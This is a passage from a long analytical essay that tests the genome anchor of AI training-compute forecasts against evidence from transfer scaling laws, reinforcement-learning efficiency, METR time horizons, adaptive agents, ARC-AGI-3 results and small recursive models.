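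The MNIST experiment supports his claim. Even with only 256 steps and a task that takes minutes to describe, the larger models had not reached the compute-efficient frontier at the longest horizons when training ended, and the fitted exponents shifted during training. The exponents from all the environments give α values between about 0.25 and 1.5, and Hilton and colleagues advise against taking them literally.

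Villalobos would keep Cotra's broad range of horizons. He also suggests training models on one concrete task with several methods, or with combinations of reward functions that have different horizons, though he had not run this experiment. The reader he was debating thought that long tasks might also need fewer data points, especially after imitation learning and fine-tuning. That claim is about M, which is much easier to measure than H. A developer who starts from a pretrained model can count the long episodes needed to reach a given level of skill.

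## How much long-horizon data can next-token pretraining replace?

Nobody has measured how many long episodes a pretrained model needs to learn a job that takes several months. Researchers have made the equivalent measurement on much easier material by comparing a pretrained model with one of the same size that starts from random parameters, and finding how much more data the second model needs to do equally well. That difference is the amount of data that pretraining replaced.

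### Effective data from transfer

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models at OpenAI to predict Python code. Some models trained only on Python. Others were first pretrained on about 24 billion characters of English text, or an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. The researchers varied both model size and the amount of Python over about four orders of magnitude, and measured each model's error on held-out Python.

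Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain error after fine-tuning on $D_F$ characters of Python, and a model trained from scratch needs $D_E$ characters to match it. The effective data from transfer, $D_T$, is the difference, $D_E - D_F$. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, and $D_T$ was about a thousand times as large as $D_F$. When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

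$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

N is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on text, k is 1.9e4, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A tenfold increase in fine-tuning data raises $D_T$ by only about 50%, so pretraining multiplies a small dataset many times over, but the multiplier shrinks towards one as the dataset grows. A tenfold increase in model size multiplies $D_T$ by 2.4.

The formula holds only while $D_F$ is at most a tenth of the data needed to bring the model close to its best possible performance. Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python and did not know whether the pattern would hold in reinforcement learning.

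The formula also has no term for the amount of pretraining. Twenty-four billion characters is about six billion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on some 6,000 times as many. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds the number of pretraining steps to the formula and defines a "transfer gap", the most that unlimited pretraining data could contribute. A heavily overtrained model is presumably near that limit for text. The two sides disagree about how much of a months-long skill lies beyond the limit, and nobody has measured the transfer gap between web text and months of work.

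### Shah's calculation

When the transfer law came out, Rohin Shah used it to estimate how much a developer would save by pretraining before fine-tuning on the long task. He warned that the calculation was "bogus", but it is still the only one that quantifies the argument.

He started with a brain-sized network of 3e14 parameters that needs 1e13 data points. He assumed the transformative task has a horizon 1e7 times longer than the pretraining task's. If M is the compute needed to train on a short-horizon version of the task, training from scratch on the full-horizon version takes 1e7 × M.

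To reduce the amount of long data, Shah made the model c times larger. Pretraining then needs $c^{0.8}$ times as much data, and each data point takes c times as much compute, so the pretraining stage costs $c^{1.8}$ × M. The transfer law gives the number of long data points still needed to reach the equivalent of 1e13:

$$D_F \approx 7.74 \times 10^{17} \, c^{-2.1}$$

Each of these costs 1e7 times as much as a short one, which gives

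$$\frac{\text{Total}}{M} = c^{1.8} + 10^{7} \times \frac{D_F}{10^{13}}$$

Total training compute is lowest when the model is about 1,163 times larger, at about 6e5 × M. That is 16 times less than training from scratch requires, but still 600,000 times more than the short-horizon task does. Shah had already expected pretraining to save a couple of orders of magnitude, so the result hardly changed his timelines.

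He saw no reason to expect k, α and β to be the same for transformative work as for completing code, and noted that other values could change the conclusion completely. He also wasn't sure that the law would hold for his enlarged network, which has about 3.5e17 parameters, because the largest models behind the fit had roughly a billion. He had other reasons for favouring shorter horizons as well.

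These figures follow from his equations, which omit the fact that a model c times larger takes c times as much compute per token, in the long stage as well as in pretraining. At his optimum the developer needs only 2.8% of the long data points, but each takes 1,163 times as much compute to process, so the long stage alone would take about 33 times as much compute as training the original network from scratch. With the missing factor of c included, the lowest total for an enlarged model is more than 4e7 × M, which is worse than not pretraining. The best choice is then to keep the network at its original size, where transfer saves about 13% of the long data.

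That correction probably understates the saving from pretraining, because a larger model might need less than 1e13 effective data points to do the task equally well. $D_T$ grows so slowly with $D_F$ that halving this target cuts the long data needed by a factor of nearly 50. The corrected total is then about 4e6 × M, a saving of a factor of a little over two.

### The same law at genome size

The genome anchor gives the model 7.5e8 parameters, so the law needs no extrapolation in model size. If the developer doesn't enlarge the model, the problem of the missing factor doesn't arise either. The formula becomes

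$$D_T \approx 4.5 \times 10^{7} \, D_F^{0.18}$$

With 2.5e8 long data points, $D_T$ is about 1.45e9, and the two add up to the 1.7e9 that Cotra's median implies. Pretraining would therefore cut the anchor's 3e33 FLOP by a factor of about seven, to about 4e32. If the model instead needs 2e10 data points, as K = 1700 and α = 0.8 imply, 1.7e10 of them still have to be long, and pretraining would cut compute by only about 15%.

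The sevenfold figure isn't robust, because it treats a five-year episode as equivalent to one character of Python. The law's constant k depends on the unit, and counting in tokens of about four characters each divides it by about three. The pretraining material matters even more. For models pretrained on half text and half code, Hernandez and colleagues found k = 2.1e5 and α = 0.096, with the same β.

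| Pretraining material | Unit equated with a long episode | Long episodes needed instead of 1.7e9 | Long episodes needed instead of 2e10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Character | 2.5e8 (7 times fewer) | 1.7e10 (1.2 times fewer) |
| Text | Token | 1.1e9 (1.5 times fewer) | 1.9e10 (1.1 times fewer) |
| Half text, half other code | Character | 4e5 (4,000 times fewer) | 1.5e10 (1.3 times fewer) |
| Half text, half other code | Token | 7e8 (2.4 times fewer) | 1.9e10 (1.1 times fewer) |

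The 4,000-fold saving appears because, for a model of this size, pretraining on other programming languages is equivalent to about 5e8 characters of Python, which is not far below the target of 1.7e9. Someone who thinks that web text is as close to a months-long job as C is to Python could therefore use this law to argue that long episodes hardly matter, but the law can't be used to test whether web text is that close. If the target is 2e10, pretraining saves very little under all four versions.

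The calculation also assumes that data is scarce throughout the long stage. If the model needs the 1.7e9 data points to get close to its best performance, 2.5e8 is 15% of them, which is above the 10% limit. When data is plentiful, pretraining can do harm. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest pretrained models never caught up with models trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough. They called this "ossification" and suggested that the weights become unable to absorb new information. They saw the effect in models of about a million parameters and thought that large models might behave differently.

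All of this applies to the compact-architecture reading, in which the model has 7.5e8 parameters. On the data-bound reading, the model has 3e14 parameters, and the law implies that pretraining would replace about 6e9 characters even without fine-tuning, which is more than the 1.7e9 required. But that 1.7e9 already excludes what the model can learn from short examples, so subtracting transfer from it would count the saving twice.

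### Whether extra pretraining makes later learning easier

More next-token pretraining did not replace more long-horizon data in at least one case, reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining did better on every test. Afterward, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on some standard question sets. It performed about as well as a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

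To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then changed their parameters by adding random noise or by fine-tuning. A change of a given size did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens. Eventually this sensitivity outweighs the benefit of further pretraining, and the fine-tuned model gets worse. A lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) reduces the damage but can prevent the model from learning the new task properly.

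This effect is directly relevant to small overtrained models. OLMo-1B had been trained on around 3,000 tokens per parameter when the effect appeared, and Qwen3-0.6B has been trained on about 60,000. The researchers did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. But a decline of 2 or 3% is small compared with the factors of thousands at issue in the genome anchor. Most of the damage was to skills the model already had. The researchers left reinforcement learning, the usual way of training on long tasks, to future work.

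Researchers have since looked for ways around the problem. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the role of the learning rate, and it cites a paper by Springer and others on a form of pretraining intended to reduce forgetting.

The best evidence on reinforcement learning points in the opposite direction. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because they could control all the training data. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, fine-tuned them on examples of move-by-move reasoning, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model got a reward only if it found every move in the solution. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with more pretraining improved faster and ended up better. The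 researchers saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

The two results may not conflict. The mathematics model had at most 200 tokens per parameter, far below the point where OLMo-1B's performance began to decline. Fine-tuning on examples and learning from rewards may also disturb a model differently. A direct test would be to apply the same reinforcement learning to OLMo-1B's checkpoints.

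Shen and colleagues also asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When compute was limited, nearly all of it should go to pretraining. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters, because further pretraining helped less and less. The tasks were puzzles a few moves long, so long horizons can't explain the increase. A developer's heavy use of compute for reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prove that long episodes are indispensable.

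### Reinforcement learning on longer tasks

Since late 2024, AI companies have trained pretrained models extensively by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) works out how this changes the amount of feedback a model gets. In next-token prediction, the model gets at most about 16 bits from each token at the start of training and perhaps 3 bits later on. If the only feedback from an episode is success or failure, the model gets at most one bit from the whole episode, however long it is.

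Companies rarely publish the length of their training episodes, so Ord estimates it from how many tokens models use on tests. The first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and a later version used about 23,000. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, METR gave OpenAI's o3 a budget of about 16 million input and output tokens, of which Ord guesses a million were output. The table converts these figures at Cotra's three tokens per second and compares them with the genome anchor's median episode of 5e8 tokens.

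| Episode | Tokens | Subjective time | Times shorter than the median episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, early in its reinforcement learning | 500 | 3 minutes | 1,000,000 |
| R1, late in its reinforcement learning | 9,000 | 50 minutes | 56,000 |
| R1, mathematics problems | 12,000 | 1.1 hours | 42,000 |
| R1, later version | 23,000 | 2.1 hours | 22,000 |
| o3, 90-minute software tasks (Ord's guess) | 1,000,000 | 3.9 days | 500 |

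A different conversion from time to tokens narrows the gap. A commenter on Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that a person experiences about 40,000 tokens a day, or 44 million in three years. At that rate, five years would be 73 million tokens, about 70 times the length of the o3 episode.

Getting enough episodes is harder. Ord estimates that GPT-4 was pretrained on about 1e13 tokens. If a company used the same compute for reinforcement learning, and each token took the same compute in both stages, it could run about a billion episodes of 10,000 tokens or ten million episodes of a million tokens. The genome anchor's median requires 1.7 billion episodes, each 500 times longer than the million-token ones.

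Ord's one-bit limit also has an implication for the anchor that he doesn't discuss. If the only feedback is success or failure, the 1.7e9 episodes at Cotra's median carry at most 1.7e9 bits, or a little over 200 megabytes, while the genome holds 750 megabytes. So if a model did have to learn a genome's worth of information, the rest would have to come from richer feedback or from something like text.

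Ord cautions that a ceiling on information doesn't measure what a model learns, that developers can reward partial success, and that a bit about whether a plan worked may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. If only the number of bits mattered, we would expect reinforcement learning on long tasks to achieve almost nothing. Ord attributes its success to teaching narrow skills in depth, whereas pretraining teaches a little about everything.

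*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance on easier and harder mathematics but barely transferred to other subjects. If long-horizon skills are equally narrow, a developer would need new long episodes for each kind of work, and the total could be large even if each kind needed few.

Developers use pretrained models to avoid starting with long episodes. The developers of *KLong* (2026), an open-source agent for very long tasks, first trained it to imitate long records of work split into pieces. They then used reinforcement learning with time limits that they extended in stages. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model topped the public ranking on AppWorld, a test of long interactive coding tasks, after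 reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome, without separate supervision of intermediate steps. This is good evidence that pretraining can make rare feedback usable, although the tasks are nowhere near months long.

### How much compute it takes, and how that grows

Reinforcement learning at first added little to the cost of training. Ord estimates that OpenAI's o1, the first of these reasoning models, cost only about 1% more to train than its base model. If o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, the extra cost would be about 10%. In July 2025, however, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, so OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from what it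 did after pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), from Digital Applied's company blog and so a weak source, relays the coding company Cursor's statement that its Composer 1.5 took more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

Reinforcement learning's share of spending is probably larger than its share of FLOP. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 5 to 20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% during pretraining. At the middle of those ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs about twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining.

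Shah's claim that a developer could fine-tune on the long task with negligible compute fits o1 quite well, but it doesn't fit Grok 4. That doesn't refute him, since companies put more compute into whatever improves their models and might have reached the same abilities with less. But their choices don't support the idea that the long stage will still need little compute as tasks get longer.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model use 100 times as many tokens to think raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times as much thinking. By October 2025, he estimated, companies had already increased reinforcement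 learning about a millionfold from a tiny base and at most doubled the total cost of training, but another millionfold increase would be impossible.

Lengthening episodes explain part of this. A chart in DeepSeek's R1 paper shows episodes growing steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over roughly 8,000 training steps, as Ord points out in the discussion under his essay. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, and 100 times as much compute pays for only ten times as many. More generally, if length grows as the power j of the step count, then

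$$\text{compute} \propto (\text{steps})^{\,j+1}$$

One commenter thought this effect was real but that reinforcement learning would scale better than Ord expected, partly because companies had been short of good training problems and would now spend more to make them. He also suggested limiting episode length, which would remove the effect but also keep the tasks short.

Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but doubts Ord's 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axis of its chart, Ord read the slopes from a few points, and a better algorithm can more than double the slope. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching any given ability falls by a factor of five to ten a year. Ord's figure describes how performance on a fixed set of problems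 improves with compute, so even if it is right, it doesn't measure horizon length.

In a controlled experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used reinforcement learning to train pretrained models on logic puzzles with set proof depths. In each puzzle, the model must find the one conclusion that follows from a set of facts, and the depth is the number of steps from the facts to that conclusion. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the depth. The exponent was 1.05 for simple if-then rules and rose to 2.60 for the richest logic, which included "and", "or", "not" and rules about all individuals.

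The number of examples rose with depth, unlike in Cotra's formula, so compute must have risen more than proportionally to depth if deeper proofs also took more tokens. With an exponent of 2.60, a proof ten times as deep takes about 400 times as many training steps. Training on proofs of increasing depth was much more efficient. The skills also carried over to some extent, with the richest logic improving scores on eight ordinary reasoning tests by up to 10.66 percentage points on average. The experiment used pretrained models, so pretraining had not removed the dependence on length.

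*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* kept a task's decision rules the same and changed only the number of actions. Longer versions made training unstable because the agent rarely succeeded and couldn't tell which actions had led to a success. Pretraining helps with the first problem, since a model that has already partly learned the task succeeds more often. It's less clear that pretraining helps with the second.

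### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements are the most common evidence that models are getting better at long tasks. Its January 2026 post *Time Horizon 1.1* gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes at a 50% success rate and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. A correction METR made in March lowers the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and cautioned that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. METR also described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

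The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about 270-fold, but it doesn't show that long tasks take little compute to learn after pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew about 60-fold, while by Ord's rough estimate companies increased reinforcement learning compute roughly a million-fold. That would have been more than enough even if the compute needed to learn a task rose faster than the task's length. The growth since GPT-5 is evidence against Ord's expectation that the gains requiring little compute were nearly over, although larger base models and better algorithms may account for some of it.

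METR measures tasks by the hours they take a skilled person, which are also a poor guide to the length of a training episode in subjective time. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about 60 times as many tokens on a task as a person would read in the time the task takes a person. If that ratio held for 16-hour tasks, an episode would last about six weeks in subjective time, which is long by the standards of Cotra's neural network anchors but about a ninth of the genome anchor's one-year minimum. The ratio may well have fallen since. Epoch AI gives an example in which a newer model needed about a ninth of the tokens to reach the same score on hard mathematics problems. It is also not public how often companies train on whole 16-hour tasks.

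*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, separates three things people often conflate: the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether the system keeps information between sessions. METR measures how long a task takes a person, which is closest to the number of steps. An agent can complete a 16-hour task by keeping notes and starting afresh on each part, even if it can't learn continuously over that time.

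METR's tasks are also mostly software work, which pretraining text covers well. A rising task time horizon is therefore good evidence that pretraining and fairly short episodes can replace long data for well-documented work. It is much weaker evidence about learning an unfamiliar job over months, because METR tests whether a model finishes a task, not whether it improves with experience.

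## What models of genome size can do on long tasks and new games

METR measures whether a model finishes a task, but Cotra's case for long horizons was about whether a model can learn one. In 2020 she suggested asking, as a small version of that question, whether a model can master an unfamiliar video game about as fast as a person, who typically needs a few hours.

### Cotra's video game test

Cotra guessed that such a model would have to be larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's. She estimated that training would cost $200 million for an ordinary network and $2.25 million if the genome set the number of data points. The table shows her multiplications redone at 1e17 FLOP per dollar, and its first row keeps the 1e11 parameters she printed by mistake.

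| Version of the test | Parameters | Hour-long data points | Training FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, formula as printed | 1e11 | 1.1e12 | 3.9e26 | $3.9 billion |
| Ordinary network, size as she describes it | 3e9 | 6.5e10 | 2.3e25 | $230 million |
| Genome-sized, K = 1700 and α = 0.8 | 7.5e8 | 2.1e10 | 7.6e24 | $75 million |
| Genome-sized, one data point per parameter | 7.5e8 | 7.5e8 | 2.7e23 | $2.7 million |

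The genome-sized run costs a few million dollars only if it uses one data point per parameter. Under her own scaling law, it is only three times cheaper than the ordinary run, so the fact that no model in 2020 could learn complex new skills over several minutes is much weaker evidence against the genome anchor than she thought.

Researchers have since built models that learn this way, at both ends of the size range.

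### An agent that adapts within minutes

The best evidence near genome size comes from a project that trained an agent directly for fast learning. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) built AdA, an agent with 353 million parameters, a little under half the genome anchor's number. AdA sees a simulated 3D world in first person. Each task has a goal, a set of objects, and rules for what happens when certain objects touch. For example, a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn into a purple cube. The researchers could hide some or all of the rules, so AdA had to find them by experiment.

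Training used meta-learning in Cotra's sense. Each episode gave the agent one to six attempts at the same task, each 10 to 40 seconds long. The world reset between attempts but the agent's memory didn't, so the agent could benefit from using an early attempt to explore. At test time the researchers froze the weights, so the agent could learn about a new task only through its memory.

AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 tasks from outside the training set. The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to people, whose scores rose at about the same rate as the agent's. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. They could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never came up in training.

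Cotra said in 2020 that there was no model of roughly genome size that learned new skills over several minutes. AdA fits that description, but in a narrow world where every task had the same controls and physics and the agent always knew its goal. A person playing an unfamiliar video game first has to work out the controls, the physics and the goal.

The training run also offers a rare check of the formula's data requirement on real meta-learning. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is about 420 years of play at 7.5 observations per second if each step is one observation. If every permitted number of attempts per episode and every permitted attempt length were equally common, the average episode lasted about 90 seconds. The run then contained about 150 million episodes, or 0.4 per parameter. Cotra's K and α imply a requirement of about 33 per parameter.

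This seems to support the view that the formula overestimates what training requires, but the comparison depends on what counts as a data point. The learning algorithm trained the agent at every step to predict its rewards, values and actions over the next few steps, so one could also count 100 billion data points lasting a second or less, or about 280 per parameter. AdA also got a head start by imitating a smaller teacher agent for its first four billion steps, and the count leaves out the teacher's own experience. So the result is compatible with anything from a fraction of Cotra's figure to several times more.

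*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which introduced a simpler grid-world version of the same kind of environment, notes that an agent needs thousands of different tasks before it can generalise, so faster adaptation at test time requires much more training beforehand. This is why Cotra expected a long horizon to require a lot of compute. AdA shows that this training is feasible for skills that take minutes. The genome anchor's five years is nearly two million times as long as 90 seconds.

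AdA was trained on at most six attempts per task but kept improving when tested on up to 13. This is one hint that the training horizon needn't match the skill exactly, though it only shows transfer to episodes about twice as long, on the same kind of task.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The closest public equivalent to Cotra's test is now ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of small puzzle games from a non-profit that builds tests on which people do better than AI. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers aimed for games that people could finish in about 20 minutes, and included a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it on first sight.

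The score measures how efficiently a player learns, counted in moves. If a strong but not exceptional human tester needs h moves for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes ten times as many moves as the person gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that completes only the first level of a five-level game can get at most one-fifteenth of the points (6.7%). The total score is the average over all games in a private set that model developers can't see.

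| Date | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Official | 0.1% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Official | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Official | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Official | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Official | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
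| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In March, the best models scored lower than they would have by solving only the introductory level of one game in ten. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The two Astra scores come from different setups on the same day. The Standard setup lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

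Large models have therefore passed something close to Cotra's video game test, though the games take about twenty minutes rather than the hour she assumed. She also measured speed in subjective time, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves and doesn't limit how long a model can think between them. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, which suggests that it read and wrote much more than a person does in twenty minutes.

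How the models acquired the skill matters more for the genome anchor than the score does. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public, and that reinforcement learning on similar puzzles is a plausible reason for the jump in its score. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 gained far less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored below the predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better logical reasoning. There is a precedent for the training explanation, though, because the foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code from ARC Prize's older puzzles without being told it.

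If companies did train on thousands of similar games, these models learned to learn games roughly as AdA did, through episodes as long as a game. That would support Cotra's expectation that the training horizon has to match the skill. If they didn't, the ability carried over from text and shorter problems, as the short-horizon view predicts. The companies haven't published enough about their training to tell which happened.

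### How much of the difficulty was memory

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzling and looked for a cause outside the model. Tests of this kind need a harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes back its moves and controls what it remembers. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some short notes. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame written with one character per cell takes 4,096 characters, so about 43 frames fit within that limit.

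OpenAI reran the games with the reasoning preserved and old material summarised instead of deleted. The score rose from 13.3% in OpenAI's comparison run (the official score is 7.8%) to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first level. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

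OpenAI has an interest in this result, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use, though he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. ARC Prize's own September results show the same effect. At the same reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard setup and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

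This is the clearest evidence available about why models fail at learning new things over many steps. Both runs used the same weights, so the failures that disappeared came from the model forgetting, not from too few parameters or the wrong training.

Perception explains some of the remaining difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the official games, cleared every level of all five. People need fewer moves than AI on the original games, but the researchers didn't find that advantage on the text versions. The comparison is crude because some puzzles are inherently spatial and don't translate to text, and because the public games are easier than the private ones. It still suggests that in March the models were much better at working out hidden rules than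 their scores implied.

The harness explains only part of a model's performance. The ARC Prize Foundation found that a harness designed by outside researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one ARC-AGI-3 game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

### Small models on the same games

StochasticGoose, a convolutional network (a type of neural network often used for images) that learned by reinforcement learning, won the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 12.58%, and that more than 1,200 people had played the games by then, most of them successfully. The preview rules were too generous for this to be evidence of human-speed learning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a system could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, and that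 the number of moves only broke ties between systems that had completed the same number of levels. The benchmark released in March 2026 stops a system after about five times the human number of moves.

Under the new rules, the leading open entries use much larger models. ARC Prize awarded its first 2026 milestone prizes to systems built on Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion. These are 36 and 41 times the genome anchor's parameter count. The winning team, Tufa Labs, let its model write and run Python code to analyse the game. It reported that its gains came from better base models and the ability to see images, and that hand-made tools made the model worse.

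The absence of smaller winners is weak evidence against smaller models. Teams in a contest choose the strongest model the hardware allows, so nobody had a reason to enter one with 0.75 billion parameters. A loss by such a model would also have been hard to interpret, because no team had trained one for this kind of learning.

### Reasoning training at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters

Small language models have improved a lot on self-contained problems. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) introduced VibeThinker-1.5B, which has twice the genome anchor's parameter count. Its developers changed the training after pretraining rather than making the model larger. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that encouraged more varied solutions, and they claim the best reasoning performance for a fraction of the usual cost.

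*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) doubled the parameters and kept the same training approach. It reports a substantial lead over other reasoning models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, and scores in the range of first-tier systems on problems whose answers a computer can check. These are the developers' own claims, and it is easy to train a model specifically for well-known tests of this kind. Even allowing for that, the result makes it hard to argue that a few billion parameters are too few for multi-step reasoning.

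VibeThinker-3B has as many parameters as Cotra's hypothetical game learner but performs about 1.8e10 FLOP per subjective second, roughly a sixth of what she assumed.

According to both reports, the small models remain clearly behind large general ones on tests that depend on knowledge. This fits the ARC Prize Foundation's observation that reasoning models in general do well where the underlying model already covers the subject and answers can be checked exactly. Competition problems state everything the solver needs, but most jobs don't, so an agent with a small model has to look up or work out what a larger one would have learned in training.

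This weakness counts less against the genome anchor than it seems to, because a genome doesn't hold much knowledge either, and people make up for that by learning for decades. A model with 7.5e8 parameters would have to do the same, so it would need somewhere to store what it learns after training. Good scores on short problems don't show whether a small model can learn this way.

The evidence on longer interactive tasks comes from larger models. The Qwen3 model that led the AppWorld ranking had 14 billion parameters, about 19 times the anchor's figure, and the ARC-AGI-3 prize winners had more. There is no comparable evidence that models below 3 billion parameters can do such work, and their failures could have several explanations.

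### Very small networks that reuse their weights

The compact-architecture reading of the genome anchor requires a network that performs about 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Cotra doubted that anyone could build one. Some recent networks get slightly closer to that ratio by running the same weights many times.

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier tests. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A person takes about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025 scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the idea into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million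 parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than most language models of the time.

As *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) explains, the network f keeps two sets of working values, a low-level one and a high-level one, and updates them in turn:

$$z_L \leftarrow f(z_L,\ z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f(z_H,\ z_L)$$

Here x is the puzzle. The model repeats the low-level update n times, does the high-level update once, and goes through this cycle m times, so a single answer takes m(n + 1) passes through the same weights. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model used a separate network for each update. Using one network for both reduced the number of parameters and improved the score.

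By a rough calculation, recursion covers a little over a third of the distance from an ordinary language model to the anchor, measured in orders of magnitude. With m = 3 and n = 6, the network makes 21 passes. On a grid of 900 cells, each pass uses every weight about 900 times, at two FLOP per use, so each answer takes about 38,000 FLOP per parameter. Spread over the 30 seconds that a person needs, this is about 1,300 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, compared with six for an ordinary language model and 13 million for the anchor. The whole network still performs a million times fewer FLOP per subjective second than a brain-sized model.

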